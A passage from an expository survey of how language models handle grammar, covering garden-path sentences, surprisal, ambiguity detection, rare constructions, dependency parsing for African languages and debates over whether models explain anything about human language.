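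Sentences with omitted words were also difficult. In "Ann photographed her dog, and Ben did too", for example, Ben may have photographed his own dog or Ann's. GPT-5.2 judged 71.1 percent of the pictures correctly for sentences of this type. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have been right about both pictures for roughly half the sentences. It was right about both for only 37 percent, which suggests that it often kept to one reading whatever the picture showed. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, did this far more. Across sentences of all types, it was right about every picture for only 9.1 percent, when guessing would have given about 23 percent.

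Some of the errors were probably failures to interpret the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.2 percent on realistic pictures and 83.4 percent on cartoons, even though the grammar does not depend on the style of the picture.

### Garden-path sentences

A garden-path sentence, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", leads the reader to a wrong parse and then rules it out.

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 language models with a question about each such sentence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four sentence types. The expected answer to every question is no. The last column shows how many percentage points GPT-5 gained when set to spend more computation on reasoning before answering.

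| Sentence and question | People | GPT-5, low effort | Gain from high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? | 13.3 | 32 | +55 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. Are there complex houses? | 18.5 | 45 | +36 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. Did the policeman see the lights? | 29.7 | 45 | +47 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? | 41.7 | 65 | +29 |

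At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 averaged 46.8 percent on these sentences. At high effort, it reached the expected reading for between about 81 and 94 percent of each type. Extra reasoning did not help every model, and it made several small ones worse. In an earlier test, *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), o1-preview did best on the first type, with 78 percent.

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because the participants saw each word for 0.4 seconds, could not look back, and had five seconds to answer. The expected answers are also strict. The first sentence leaves out what the man hunted, and a reader may reasonably suppose it was the deer. A policeman who saw that the lights were off may also have seen the lights. Some of the answers marked as errors, from both people and models, are therefore reasonable inferences.

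Nested clauses gave the opposite result. Given "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", GPT-5 identified whom the student liked 98 percent of the time, even at low effort, while people did so 32.3 percent of the time. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that nested clauses mainly strain memory, which models have plenty of, while garden-path sentences require a reader to discard an interpretation.

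Language models do not seem to fully discard a mistaken interpretation. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, gave open models a garden-path sentence, in which a noun at first appears to be an object, followed by the start of another sentence, such as "While the nurse washed". On average, the garden-path sentence doubled the odds that the models would continue with an object, as in "washed the baby", compared with control sentences that had the same punctuation or the same verb. The effect was about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which the noun really was an object.

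A model that predicts the next word computes its vectors for "the deer" before it reaches "ran" and does not revise them afterwards. When Ding replaced these vectors in the two largest models tested for this, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, almost all of the effect disappeared. A wrong analysis has a similar lingering effect on people, even though they understand most sentences without trouble. In a 2006 experiment, people completed such fragments with an object 33.6 percent of the time after a garden-path sentence and 29.1 percent after a version with a comma.

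### Why models are less surprised than people

Garden-path sentences lead people to a wrong analysis, and people slow down sharply at the word that exposes it. A common theory attributes the delay to the word's surprisal, or how unexpected it is. Surprisal is the error used in next-word training, measured in bits, so a word with a probability of 1/16 has a surprisal of 4 bits. Probabilities from language models predict reading times fairly well for ordinary text, but not for garden-path sentences.

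*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* compares predicted and measured reading delays for sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", which means that the girl who was given the lamb remained calm. By the probabilities of GPT-2, a model from 2019, the words that settle the structure are about 4 bits more surprising than in a version with "who was fed". Each extra bit adds about two milliseconds of reading time in ordinary sentences, so the predicted delay is about 8 milliseconds, but the measured delay was more than 300.

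One possible reason is that a language model can keep many analyses open while a person keeps only a few. The study tested this with models that predict words and build parse trees at the same time, limiting the number of trees kept to between 1 and 1,000. Keeping only a few trees increased the predicted delay, usually most with a limit between two and ten, but the delay was still far too small.

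The researchers then removed every tree with the correct structure, leaving only the wrong analysis. The predicted difficulty was still much too small, because the models gave the next word too much probability even when it was ungrammatical under that analysis. The researchers concluded that people probably do something extra, such as going back to repair the structure, and that surprisal does not capture the effort this takes.

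In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) reply that the models' probabilities may be at fault rather than the theory. They trained GPT-2 further so that its surprisal matched people's reading times on garden-path sentences, then tested it on sentences with different key words. Before this training, the smallest GPT-2 predicted 7 to 19 percent of the human delay, depending on the type of sentence. Afterwards it predicted 73 to 83 percent and also fitted reading times for ordinary text better.

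The method could not reproduce every pattern. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", and the best retrained model predicted only 22 percent of that difference. This failure makes the success with garden-path sentences more convincing. But fitting probabilities to reading times does not show that people's expectations match those probabilities. Yoshida and colleagues worry that no result could refute the theory if any training is allowed.

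Kuno's parser at Harvard had to keep track of every possible analysis to be sure of finding the right one. A language model can continue processing with little difficulty after a word that makes a human reader stop. This low surprise makes it a poorer model of human reading, but may make it more robust at processing text.

### Recognising that a sentence is ambiguous

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 sentence pairs, about a third of them ambiguous. One pair is "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple". The second sentence contradicts the first if John and Anna are married to each other, but not if each is married to someone else.

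The researchers asked models to write out the different meanings of ambiguous sentences. In a sample of 50 examples, human judges accepted 32 percent of GPT-4's answers and about 90 percent of those written by annotators. GPT-4 also contradicted itself in 76 percent of cases with two possible meanings, agreeing that the sentence might have either meaning, that it could only have the first, and that it could only have the second.

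Liu and colleagues also tested models less directly, by checking whether they assigned higher probability to text that continued a real meaning of the sentence than to text that continued an altered sentence. FLAN-T5, a smaller model, did so for 81 percent of the ambiguous sentences, compared with about 33 percent by chance. Yet the judges had accepted none of its answers in the writing test. A model's predictions can therefore reflect several meanings even if the model cannot list them.

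AmbiEnt is weak evidence about grammar, because only about 9 percent of its ambiguities were syntactic. GPT-4 is also an old model by 2026 standards. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) tested newer models on business tasks that each contained three planted ambiguities, and asked them to identify each ambiguity's type. GPT-5.1 identified 88 percent correctly, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 92 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 96 percent. But the prompt specified exactly three ambiguities, so the test could not show whether the models would report ambiguities in a clear text.

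False alarms are a problem in such tests, because a high detection score alone may mean only that a model calls too many things ambiguous. *Correct-Detect* (2025) used sentences with pronouns, some clear and some ambiguous, like "she" in "Anna told Maria that she had won". With one prompt, OpenAI's o3 identified 73 percent of the ambiguous pronouns but answered only 42 percent of the clear cases correctly. With a second prompt, it identified 84 percent of the ambiguous pronouns but answered only 36 percent of the clear cases correctly.

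A model may recognise an ambiguity without mentioning it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models said yes for about 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones, but also for many clear ones. When given only the question, the models nearly always answered it. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but for at most about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions.

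Adding relevant passages from Wikipedia made the models more accurate but even less likely to ask for clarification. Su and Cardie suspect that training is responsible, because people who rate answers tend to reward direct ones. The newest models in the study were GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, so later models may behave differently. The study also used mostly incomplete questions rather than structurally ambiguous ones.

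If training causes the problem, it may also help fix it. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trained a small, four-billion-parameter model to handle requests that have more than one valid answer. A later version of the paper compared this model with GPT-5.4 on ambiguous questions to databases. The researchers concluded that such training matters more than model size or reasoning time.

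### Rare constructions

A grammar writer who has never thought of "The more, the merrier" will leave it out of the grammar. A language model might similarly miss a rare construction if its training text contains too few examples. In 2024 Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald tested this with phrases like "a beautiful five days". The pattern is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun, and English speakers do not say "a five days".

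*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) examines a rare construction in which "a" is combined with a plural noun, as in "a beautiful five days". The researchers trained transformers on about 100 million words, roughly the amount a child might hear and read while growing up. They then removed every sentence with the construction from the text and trained new models from scratch. The new models still preferred the correct pattern to altered versions, such as "a five beautiful days", more often than chance would explain. The paper concludes that they had learned it from related patterns such as "a few days", which also combines "a" with a plural noun and is much more common.

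Misra and Mahowald's experiment is strong evidence because they controlled the models' training text. Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model can be sure that its training text lacked a rare phrase. The result also weakens the idea that a learner must encounter every exception separately, because a pattern that looks irregular next to the general rules can still be predictable from other, smaller patterns.

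The experiment tested the form of a construction but not its meaning. In 2022, Leonie Weissweiler and colleagues tested BERT and two similar models on sentences like "The more, the merrier." The models could distinguish real examples from sentences that only looked like them. But when the text stated that "the stronger you are, the faster you are" and that one person was stronger than another, they could not reliably infer who was faster.

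Those models were small, and later ones are much better at inference of all kinds. Some difficulty remained in 2025, when Wesley Scivetti and colleagues tested models including OpenAI's o1 on several constructions. The models scored more than 40 percent lower when they had to distinguish constructions that share a grammatical form but differ in meaning. In "She hammered the metal flat," for example, the hammering made the metal flat, but in "She ate the fish raw," the fish was already raw. There is less evidence on whether the leading models of 2026 still make such mistakes.

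### Rules and analogy in word formation

The past-tense debate left open whether a network that handles regular and irregular words has learned rules. Testing regular words cannot answer this question, because a rule and a comparison with similar known words predict the same form. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues therefore studied the nouns that English speakers form from adjectives, which are less predictable.

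Some adjectives leave little choice about which ending turns them into nouns. Those in *-able* usually take *-ity*, as in *available* and *availability*, and those in *-ish* take *-ness*, as in *selfish* and *selfishness*. Adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* vary, as in *sensitivity* but *effectiveness*, and *curiosity* but *nervousness*. An invented adjective such as *plomive* could become either *plomivity* or *plomiveness*.

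*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-J, a model from 2021 whose training text is public. The researchers used this text to build two simpler programs. One learned rules about which ending follows which kind of adjective. The other stored the known words and chose the ending found on the most similar ones. The researchers then gave all three systems the same invented adjectives.

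Both programs matched GPT-J equally well on the predictable types, but the program that worked by analogy matched it much better on the variable types. GPT-J was also more confident about common words than rare ones, even where the ending was completely regular. This is further evidence for analogy, because a rule would treat all such words alike.

GPT-J seems to produce regular and irregular nouns in the same way, much as Rumelhart and McClelland had proposed for verbs. The study covers one old model and one small part of English, and a larger model might behave more as if it had rules. The study also does not show that people work by analogy, but it suggests that a program can handle partly regular vocabulary well without identifying which words are exceptions.

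### Writing out a parse

Linguists and parser developers need an explicit analysis of a sentence, and how well language models produce one depends heavily on the notation. Dependency trees are usually given two scores. The unlabelled score is the percentage of words attached to the right head, and the labelled score also requires the right name for the relation, such as "subject" or "object".

When Coppola asked GPT-4o for complete dependency trees in spring 2025, it scored 12.4 unlabelled and 7.9 labelled, compared with 91.3 and 88.6 for the Stanford parser. GPT-4o's trees often broke basic rules, for instance by giving inconsistent heads. Coppola concluded that language models are useful for resolving ambiguities but that a program needs a grammar to produce exact structures.

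A score of 12.4 is probably too low to be explained mainly by ignorance of grammar. In Hewitt and Manning's test, linking each word to the next recovered nearly half of the links when direction was ignored. To write a dependency tree, a model typically has to number every word and give the number of its head, so one counting mistake can make many links wrong. The test was also small; Coppola's related test of parts of speech used 25 sentences.

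In that test, GPT-4o mini gave about 90 percent of the words the expected part of speech. Coppola looked through the errors and found many in which the model's answer was arguably right and the treebank followed a convention. Such conventions can have a large effect on parsing scores. Two common schemes analyse "The cat sat on the mat" differently:

| Word | Head under Universal Dependencies | Head if prepositions are heads |
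|---|---|---|
| The | cat | cat |
| cat | sat | sat |
| sat | none (root) | none (root) |
| on | mat | sat |
| the | mat | mat |
| mat | sat | on |

A parser that followed the second scheme perfectly would get only four of six words right under the first, or 67 percent, although both trees represent the same reading. Such a mismatch may explain why spaCy, a widely used parser, scored far below the trained parser Stanza in Ghaly's *DPH Parser* (2026). On English treebanks that follow Universal Dependencies, Stanza attached about 89 percent of words correctly and spaCy 57 to 59 percent. Ghaly points out that the spaCy model was the smallest available and had no training on these treebanks. But spaCy's English models also treat prepositions as heads, so many of its apparent errors were probably differences of convention. Ghaly's hand-written grammar of 148 rules scored about 53 percent.

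Newer models can do better with less rigid notation. Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes asked several models to analyse sentences as a linguist would, including by drawing trees of phrases. They reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o1 was far better at this than earlier models such as GPT-4. o1 drew two trees for "Rowan fed his pet chicken", one in which the chicken is the pet and one in which the pet eats chicken. Drawing both requires a model to notice the ambiguity as well as write out each structure.

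### Languages with little annotated text

Most of these tests used English, for which models have an enormous amount of text. African languages make up nearly a third of the world's linguistic diversity, but fewer than 15 of the 186 languages in a recent release of Universal Dependencies are African or African-based. *AfriSUD* (Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues, 2026) presents treebanks for nine African languages: Hausa, Naija, Wolof, Yorùbá, Efik, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, Runyankore and isiXhosa. Each treebank has 464 to 1,491 sentences, compared with about 40,000 in the standard English training set.

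The researchers trained parsers on part of each treebank and compared them with large language models, which received either instructions alone or instructions with five annotated sentences. The table gives averages over the nine languages.

| System | Annotated examples | Unlabelled score | Labelled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanza | Training set | 84.4 | 77.5 |
| AfroXLMR, a transformer adapted to African languages | Training set | 83.1 | 73.9 |
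| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 65.8 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Five | 73.0 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 40.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Five | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Five | 48.2 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Training sets of all nine languages | 66.9 | 58.0 |

Stanza beat the best language model by 18 points on the labelled score after training on roughly 300 to 1,000 sentences per language. Training also brought Gemma, a fairly small open model, almost level with Gemini. For this task, training on a modest amount of annotated text helped more than using a much larger model.

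Five examples raised GPT-5.2's labelled score by 36 points. That few examples cannot teach a model much Wolof or Swahili, so much of its original shortfall must have come from unfamiliarity with the notation. Gemini's errors suggest the same problem. Without examples, it never used the special labels for possessives or for serial verbs, which are chains of verbs that act as one predicate. But it attached 65 percent of the possessives and 46 percent of the serial verbs to the right head, often under a more general label.

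Other errors concerned the structure itself. In Naija, an English-based creole, a main verb can follow several auxiliaries, as in *don … dey … fit … go*. The treebank makes each auxiliary the head of the next part of the chain. Gemini tended to flatten such chains and found the right head for only 39 percent of these relations across the nine languages. Some annotation schemes do not treat auxiliaries as heads, so differences in convention may explain part of this result too.

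Working separately, the annotators chose the same head and label for 76 percent of words in Kinyarwanda and 80 percent in Yorùbá. Stanza scored 79 on both languages against the final version the annotators settled on, so parsers may have little room to improve on these languages without clearer annotation guidelines.

Efik's annotators agreed on 86 percent of words, but Stanza scored only 58.3 on the language. Treebank size does not explain the low score, since the treebanks for Efik, Runyankore and isiXhosa each contain about 8,000 words, and Stanza scored 80.7 on Runyankore and 77.1 on isiXhosa. The Efik treebank also differs from the others in its text, which came from school primers, and in its annotation, which splits many words into smaller parts.

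These scores measure how well a system reproduces a treebank, not how well Gemini understands or writes Hausa. But a model needs enough ordinary text to learn irregular expressions from it, and many languages have little. Misra and Mahowald's models could learn a rare construction without examples of it because their training text contained many related common phrases, such as "a few days". With much less text, a model has fewer common patterns from which to work out the rare ones.

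## Competing explanations of the difficulty

Researchers largely agree about what the older programs could not do, but they disagree about why. Some blame the whole attempt to describe language with rules. Others think the rules were mostly sound and that programs lacked the knowledge to choose among the analyses the rules allowed. Many engineers instead blame a shortage of data and computing power. Noam Chomsky and some other linguists hold that language models are an engineering success that explains nothing about language. If they are right, the models' success cannot show what was wrong with earlier theories.

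### The case against rules

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025) argues that people do not produce or understand sentences by rule. A rule, in the paper's sense, is a general pattern, such as VP → V NP, with variables that accept any word of the right category, regardless of its meaning, its frequency or the context. In this view, speakers instead know a network of hundreds of thousands of constructions, and each slot in a construction has its own restrictions.

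One example is "X is the new Y", as in "50 is the new 40". X has to play the part in the culture that Y used to play. Most pairs of nouns don't fit, so "Orange is the new oil" makes little sense. Two things of the same kind can also fail, as in "103 is the new 101".

If most of language works like this, writing rules was bound to fail. General rules allow "Explain him the problem" and "the tall winds", which English speakers avoid. Rules for combining word meanings also fail on ordinary phrases, since green tea is more yellow than green and a green card is a permit.

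The best evidence for this explanation is that language models, which contain no hand-written rules, use language far better than the programs that had them. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) connects this success with usage-based linguists, who think that grammar emerges from the statistics of how people use language and that its categories are matters of degree. Their theories were hard to turn into working programs, and Futrell and Mahowald regard language models as proof that such ideas can work. In BERT's vectors, for example, the subjects of passive verbs look less like typical subjects than the subjects of active verbs with an object.

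Some people who build these systems disagree. In a 2024 survey of 79 researchers that Weissweiler and colleagues cite, 39 percent thought explicit rules were necessary, and 87 percent thought language models were still not good enough at building the meaning of a phrase from its parts.

Much depends on how specific a rule can be before it counts as a construction. The English Resource Grammar covers most edited English with a detailed dictionary and explicit rules, some of them very narrow. Probabilistic grammars also take frequency into account. Weissweiler and colleagues accept that some constructions are as general as rules, so early grammars may have lacked detail and frequency information more than a different kind of unit. FoG used a grammar to write Canadian weather reports, so the claim that nobody ever used rules to produce language is also too strong.

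In one of 25 commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald's article, the linguist Thomas McCoy raised the possibility that language models might even have learned rules by themselves. In their response to the commentaries, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) agree that this is possible and worth testing. But they think the models' success favours the neural network researchers of the 1980s, who expected such a method to work, over linguists who did not.

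### Missing knowledge

Kuno and Oettinger thought ambiguity was the most serious problem for their Harvard analyzer, and Bar-Hillel thought resolving it often required knowledge of the world. Together these views suggest another explanation, which is that a grammar of manageable size can analyse most sentences but gives many analyses of each. Choosing the right one takes information about particular words and the world, which programs lacked until they could learn it from text.

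The eventual coverage of the English Resource Grammar supports the claim about grammar. The attachment experiments of the 1990s support the claim about choice, since programs often failed even when they had only two structures to choose between. In work on meaning, linguists similarly had success in formalising words such as "every" and "if", but found ordinary nouns and verbs harder. Futrell and Mahowald recall that complete systems, which also needed world knowledge and context, were always brittle.

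Knowledge about particular words is partly grammar, which is a problem for this explanation. A parser needs the kind of detail in Gross's verb tables both to find analyses and to choose among them. In the 2004 test of the English Resource Grammar, many sentences got no analysis at all, so the parser had none to choose from. Missing knowledge also explains less about generation than about parsing, because a program can have a single clear meaning to express and all the relevant facts, and still write "powerful tea" instead of "strong tea".

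### Data and computing power

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson" that methods with built-in human expertise eventually lose to general methods that can use more computing power. Opitz, Wein and Schneider (2025), in *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics*, write that for language this would mean the best approach is to feed enormous amounts of data into a fairly general learning system, with no help from linguists.

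Learning theory had given researchers a reason to doubt that very large networks would work well. A model with too few adjustable numbers cannot fit its training examples, and one with too many can memorise them and then do badly on new ones, so the usual advice was to restrict what a model could learn. In the late 2010s, experiments showed that if a network keeps growing past the point where it can memorise everything, its error on new examples often falls again. Futrell and Mahowald explain that large networks can represent almost any pattern but tend to settle on simple ones.

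The best evidence for this explanation comes from comparing models of different sizes. A leading neural model of 2011 produced phrases such as "consistent street forests", and its designers called it surprisingly good. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but was more than 100 times as large. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that GPT-2's common-sense knowledge was close to useless, while about two thirds of GPT-3's was good.

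But more data was not enough for every method. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig et al., 2024) dates the first era of large language models to 2005, when researchers began to build huge n-gram models for translation. These models count short sequences of words. Google's 2007 model used an enormous amount of text but still could not generalise from one sequence to a similar one. Sutton's lesson therefore fits neural networks, which were the right kind of method but had too little data, better than it fits n-gram models or hand-written grammars.

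Some parts of language don't seem to need enormous scale. Misra and Mahowald's models learned a rare construction from about 100 million words. Futrell and Mahowald estimate that training a small model of this sort at home uses about 36 cents' worth of electricity. Models probably need more of their data to learn about the world than to learn grammar.

### Do language models explain anything about language?

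Chomsky and linguists who share his approach want a theory of language to explain why children can learn some languages and not others. A system that could learn any pattern equally well would not help explain this, even if it wrote perfect English. Futrell and Mahowald, who reject the argument, compare it to an objection to Ptolemy's astronomy. Ptolemy could match the movements of the planets by adding circles to his model, but enough circles can match almost any movement, so the match revealed little about the planets.

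Johan Bolhuis and colleagues take this position in *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025). They call the models "useless for linguistics" because the models analyse strings of words and need vast amounts of data, while children need little. On this view, the failure of older programs is not evidence against linguists' grammars either. Futrell and Mahowald partly agree, since generative linguists were studying the structure of language, not how to build a machine that uses it. They add that generative linguistics did have a large influence on one area of engineering, the design of programming languages.

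The strongest argument for this position is that language models learn differently from children. They usually learn from far more words than a child hears, and in a different order. Lidz and Howitt argue in *LLMs are not children* that formal linguistic theory still offers a better explanation than language models do of what human languages are like and how children learn them.

The claim that a system that learns from strings can represent only strings is weaker. Futrell and Mahowald trace it to an argument Chomsky made in 1957, which Pereira had already answered with a small statistical model. Learning from strings does not impose that limit, just as children who learn from sounds can represent more than sounds.

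Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on simplified English in which every verb came directly after its subject. The text therefore fitted two rules equally well: a verb agrees with its subject, or it agrees with the nearest noun before it. They then tested the networks on sentences such as "The key to the cabinets is on the table", where the two rules require different verb forms. The networks tended to make the verb agree with its subject, although nothing in the training text had required this.

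### Experiments on impossible languages

In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". *Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this claim by training small GPT-2 models on English and on altered forms of it that no human community could plausibly speak. The table applies some of the rules used to alter English to an invented sentence. It is slightly simplified because it moves whole words, while most of the rules moved word pieces.

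| Language | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| English | She waters her old plants daily | Normal order |
| Random shuffle | old daily She plants her waters | A new random order for every sentence |
| Fixed shuffle | plants She daily her waters old | One arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length |
| Local shuffle | her She waters daily old plants | The same reordering within every group of three |
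| Even and odd | She her plants waters old daily | Every other word, then the rest |
| Reversal | daily plants old her waters She | Backwards |
| Counting | She water her old plants daily S | The marker S, for a singular verb, comes four words after the verb |

The researchers trained five models on each language and measured their perplexity on new sentences. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely pieces a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. The random shuffle was hardest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones, which got easier as the groups got smaller. English was the easiest throughout. The reversed languages were only somewhat harder than a matching version of English, and the counting languages hardly differed from their matching versions.

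Counting rules matter most to the debate because linguists often give them as examples of what no human language has. Kallini and colleagues therefore tested how well their GPT-2 models predicted the marker itself. The models did best when it came directly after the verb, which is the more natural rule. They could also learn to put it four places later, though less well, and they did better when counting word pieces than when counting words.

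Kallini and colleagues think this preference comes from information locality, the tendency for words that predict each other to appear close together. Shuffling destroys this property. Human languages have it, perhaps because people also process sentences word by word.

Critics doubt that the experiment tested the right contrast. The linguist Tim Hunter pointed out in 2025 that it did not compare impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. A rule that puts a marker directly after the verb, for instance, does not require a model to know where any phrase ends. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) relays this objection. It also cites a study of several languages in which GPT-2 usually learned real languages better than impossible ones, although its perplexity did not always separate the two.

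*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) uses a stricter standard, under which an altered language must differ from its original by more than real languages differ from one another. Otherwise, a learning curve alone cannot show whether a language is possible. The paper concludes that the models fail by this standard.

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (February 2026) reported a small experiment with the opposite result. GPT-2's error was 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 when the negation rule depended on whether a number was odd or even, and 1.81 on reversed text. The study had only one training run for each language. Reversal also hurt performance much more than in Kallini and colleagues' experiment, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the set-up.

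The evidence about people is also limited. In a 2003 study that Futrell and Mahowald cite, volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Adults might treat such rules as puzzles, so the result does not show that a child could acquire them, but it weakens any argument that assumes people cannot learn them.

The claim that language models learn every language equally well is therefore wrong, at least for GPT-2. The models' preferences may still not match the limits of human language. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), Kallini and Christopher Potts suggest the more modest goal of using the models to find out which built-in preferences help a learner with language.

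### Replies from 2026

Several of the 2026 replies concern what researchers could learn about the human mind from a language model. In *Are language models models?*, Resnik accepts that language models are good tools but thinks calling them models of cognition is an overstatement. Resnik compares them to aliens who learned to write by reading everything people have written, and sees no reason to expect their brains to work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald reply that scientists would still learn a great deal by studying such aliens, even if their brains turned out to be very different from ours.

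Brain recordings have not settled the matter. Language models' internal states help predict activity in the brain's language areas, but *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that nobody has a criterion for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation. Vision researchers already knew the order of the brain's processing stages and could compare a network's layers with them, but there is no equivalent for language.

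Sceptics have also tested models with strange grammar questions. Elliot Murphy and colleagues asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were unsure. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the intended answer and added a sensible qualification. One question proves little, but a model can evidently do this kind of analysis, which many fluent speakers would find confusing.

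In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), Gary Lupyan argues that it is unscientific to judge the models by how well they fit one theory of language, when the theory may be wrong.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

More than one of these explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it | Evidence so far |
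|---|---|---|
| Language does not follow rules | Models handle common words better than rare ones even in completely regular patterns | GPT-J did so when it formed nouns from adjectives |
| Knowledge for choosing was missing | A hand-written grammar works well once a language model chooses among its analyses | GPT-4 chose well between two attachments, but in a test of only 20 sentences and without such a grammar |
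| Data and computing power were missing | An older method catches up when it gets modern amounts of text | N-gram models did not; neural networks improved greatly |
| Language models explain nothing about language | Models learn counting rules as easily as phrase-based rules, while children cannot learn counting rules | GPT-2 had some preference for natural languages, but the crucial comparison with phrase-based rules is disputed |

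Parsing scores roughly separate the effects of better methods from those of more data. With only the Penn Treebank for training, Kitaev and Klein's transformer beat the best older statistical parsers by about three points, a gain from a better method. Adding data through BERT's pretraining raised the score by another two. The comparison is imperfect, since BERT is also a larger network and some older scores leave out long sentences, but it suggests that neither method nor data was enough alone.

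The explanation that attributes the difficulty to rules is the hardest to test, because its supporters and opponents can describe the same behaviour differently. If a model has a mechanism that works well for most verbs but less well for rare ones, one side can call it a flexible construction and the other an imperfectly learned rule. A fair test would have to specify in advance how much a rule may vary with word frequency.

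### How researchers saw the change

In 2025 Quanta Magazine published interviews with 19 current and former language researchers. Many had not expected the transformer to matter. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University recalled one of its designers stressing how little insight about language had gone into it. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas had not realised that such a model could do amazing things with enough data, and he still thinks it is conceptually the wrong model.

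For several researchers, GPT-3 was the turning point. Christopher Potts of Stanford gave it logic questions to expose it as a "party trick", then admitted to his group that it was much more. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on problems from his former students' dissertations and found that what had taken a student five years now seemed possible in a month. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people at a leading conference asked whether that conference would be the field's last.

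Others deny that the problem is solved. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen said she was not worried about the field's future because she did not think language was "done". Emily Bender of the University of Washington called the turn towards chatbots for every task a dead end. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller had argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They illustrated the argument with an imaginary octopus that learns to imitate people's messages without knowing anything about life on land. Their claim is about understanding, so fluent output alone cannot refute it.

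The researchers also disagreed about whether language models were a paradigm shift. Tal Linzen of New York University would never have expected a model to carry out a typed instruction. Rogers thought the principle had not changed, because researchers had been training models on large amounts of text and applying the results to other tasks since the word vectors of 2013. McCoy thought the biggest change for linguistics was that old philosophical questions had become testable.

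The magazine chose whom to interview, so its article shows the range of opinion but not how common each view is. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports similar disagreements in interviews with 26 researchers. Some described making models larger as an easy and reliable recipe, while a minority thought it was producing new kinds of behaviour. Some spoke of "solving" language processing, but when asked what this meant, most said that researchers could solve a test, but rarely or never a problem.

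### What linguistic knowledge is still used for

Opitz and colleagues acknowledge that developers no longer need explicit linguistic knowledge to get high accuracy on every task. They argue that the field still depends on it in six areas, which they abbreviate as RELIES: resources, evaluation, low-resource settings, interpretability, explanation and the study of language. Most of these involve testing and studying systems more than building them, so the argument is largely compatible with Sutton's.

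Evaluation has become harder as text has become more fluent. In a 2021 study of machine translation, only professional translators ranked the systems correctly, while untrained online workers did not. Another study from the same year found that most automatic scoring methods gave too small a penalty when a translation reversed a negation, a flaw that researchers had to know to test for.

Linguistics also provides the vocabulary for describing what happens inside a model. Researchers need the concept of a subject before they can look for a verb's subject in a network's vectors. Futrell and Mahowald make the same point about their own experiments, nearly all of which began with a pattern that linguists had already described.

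Linguistic knowledge can still help to build systems for languages with little text. A single word in some Indigenous languages of Canada can contain as much information as an English sentence, so a speech recogniser that relies on a list of whole words will constantly encounter words that are not on the list. In a 2024 experiment, language models that were given a grammar book translated a language with very little text with some success. Even the largest model did considerably worse than a linguist who had read the same book, which another linguist had written.

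Linguists also run parsers over large collections of text to search for grammatical patterns, such as passives with a pronoun as the subject, and not just for particular words. For simple analyses of very large collections, an ordinary parser is often still the practical choice because it needs much less computing power than a large language model.
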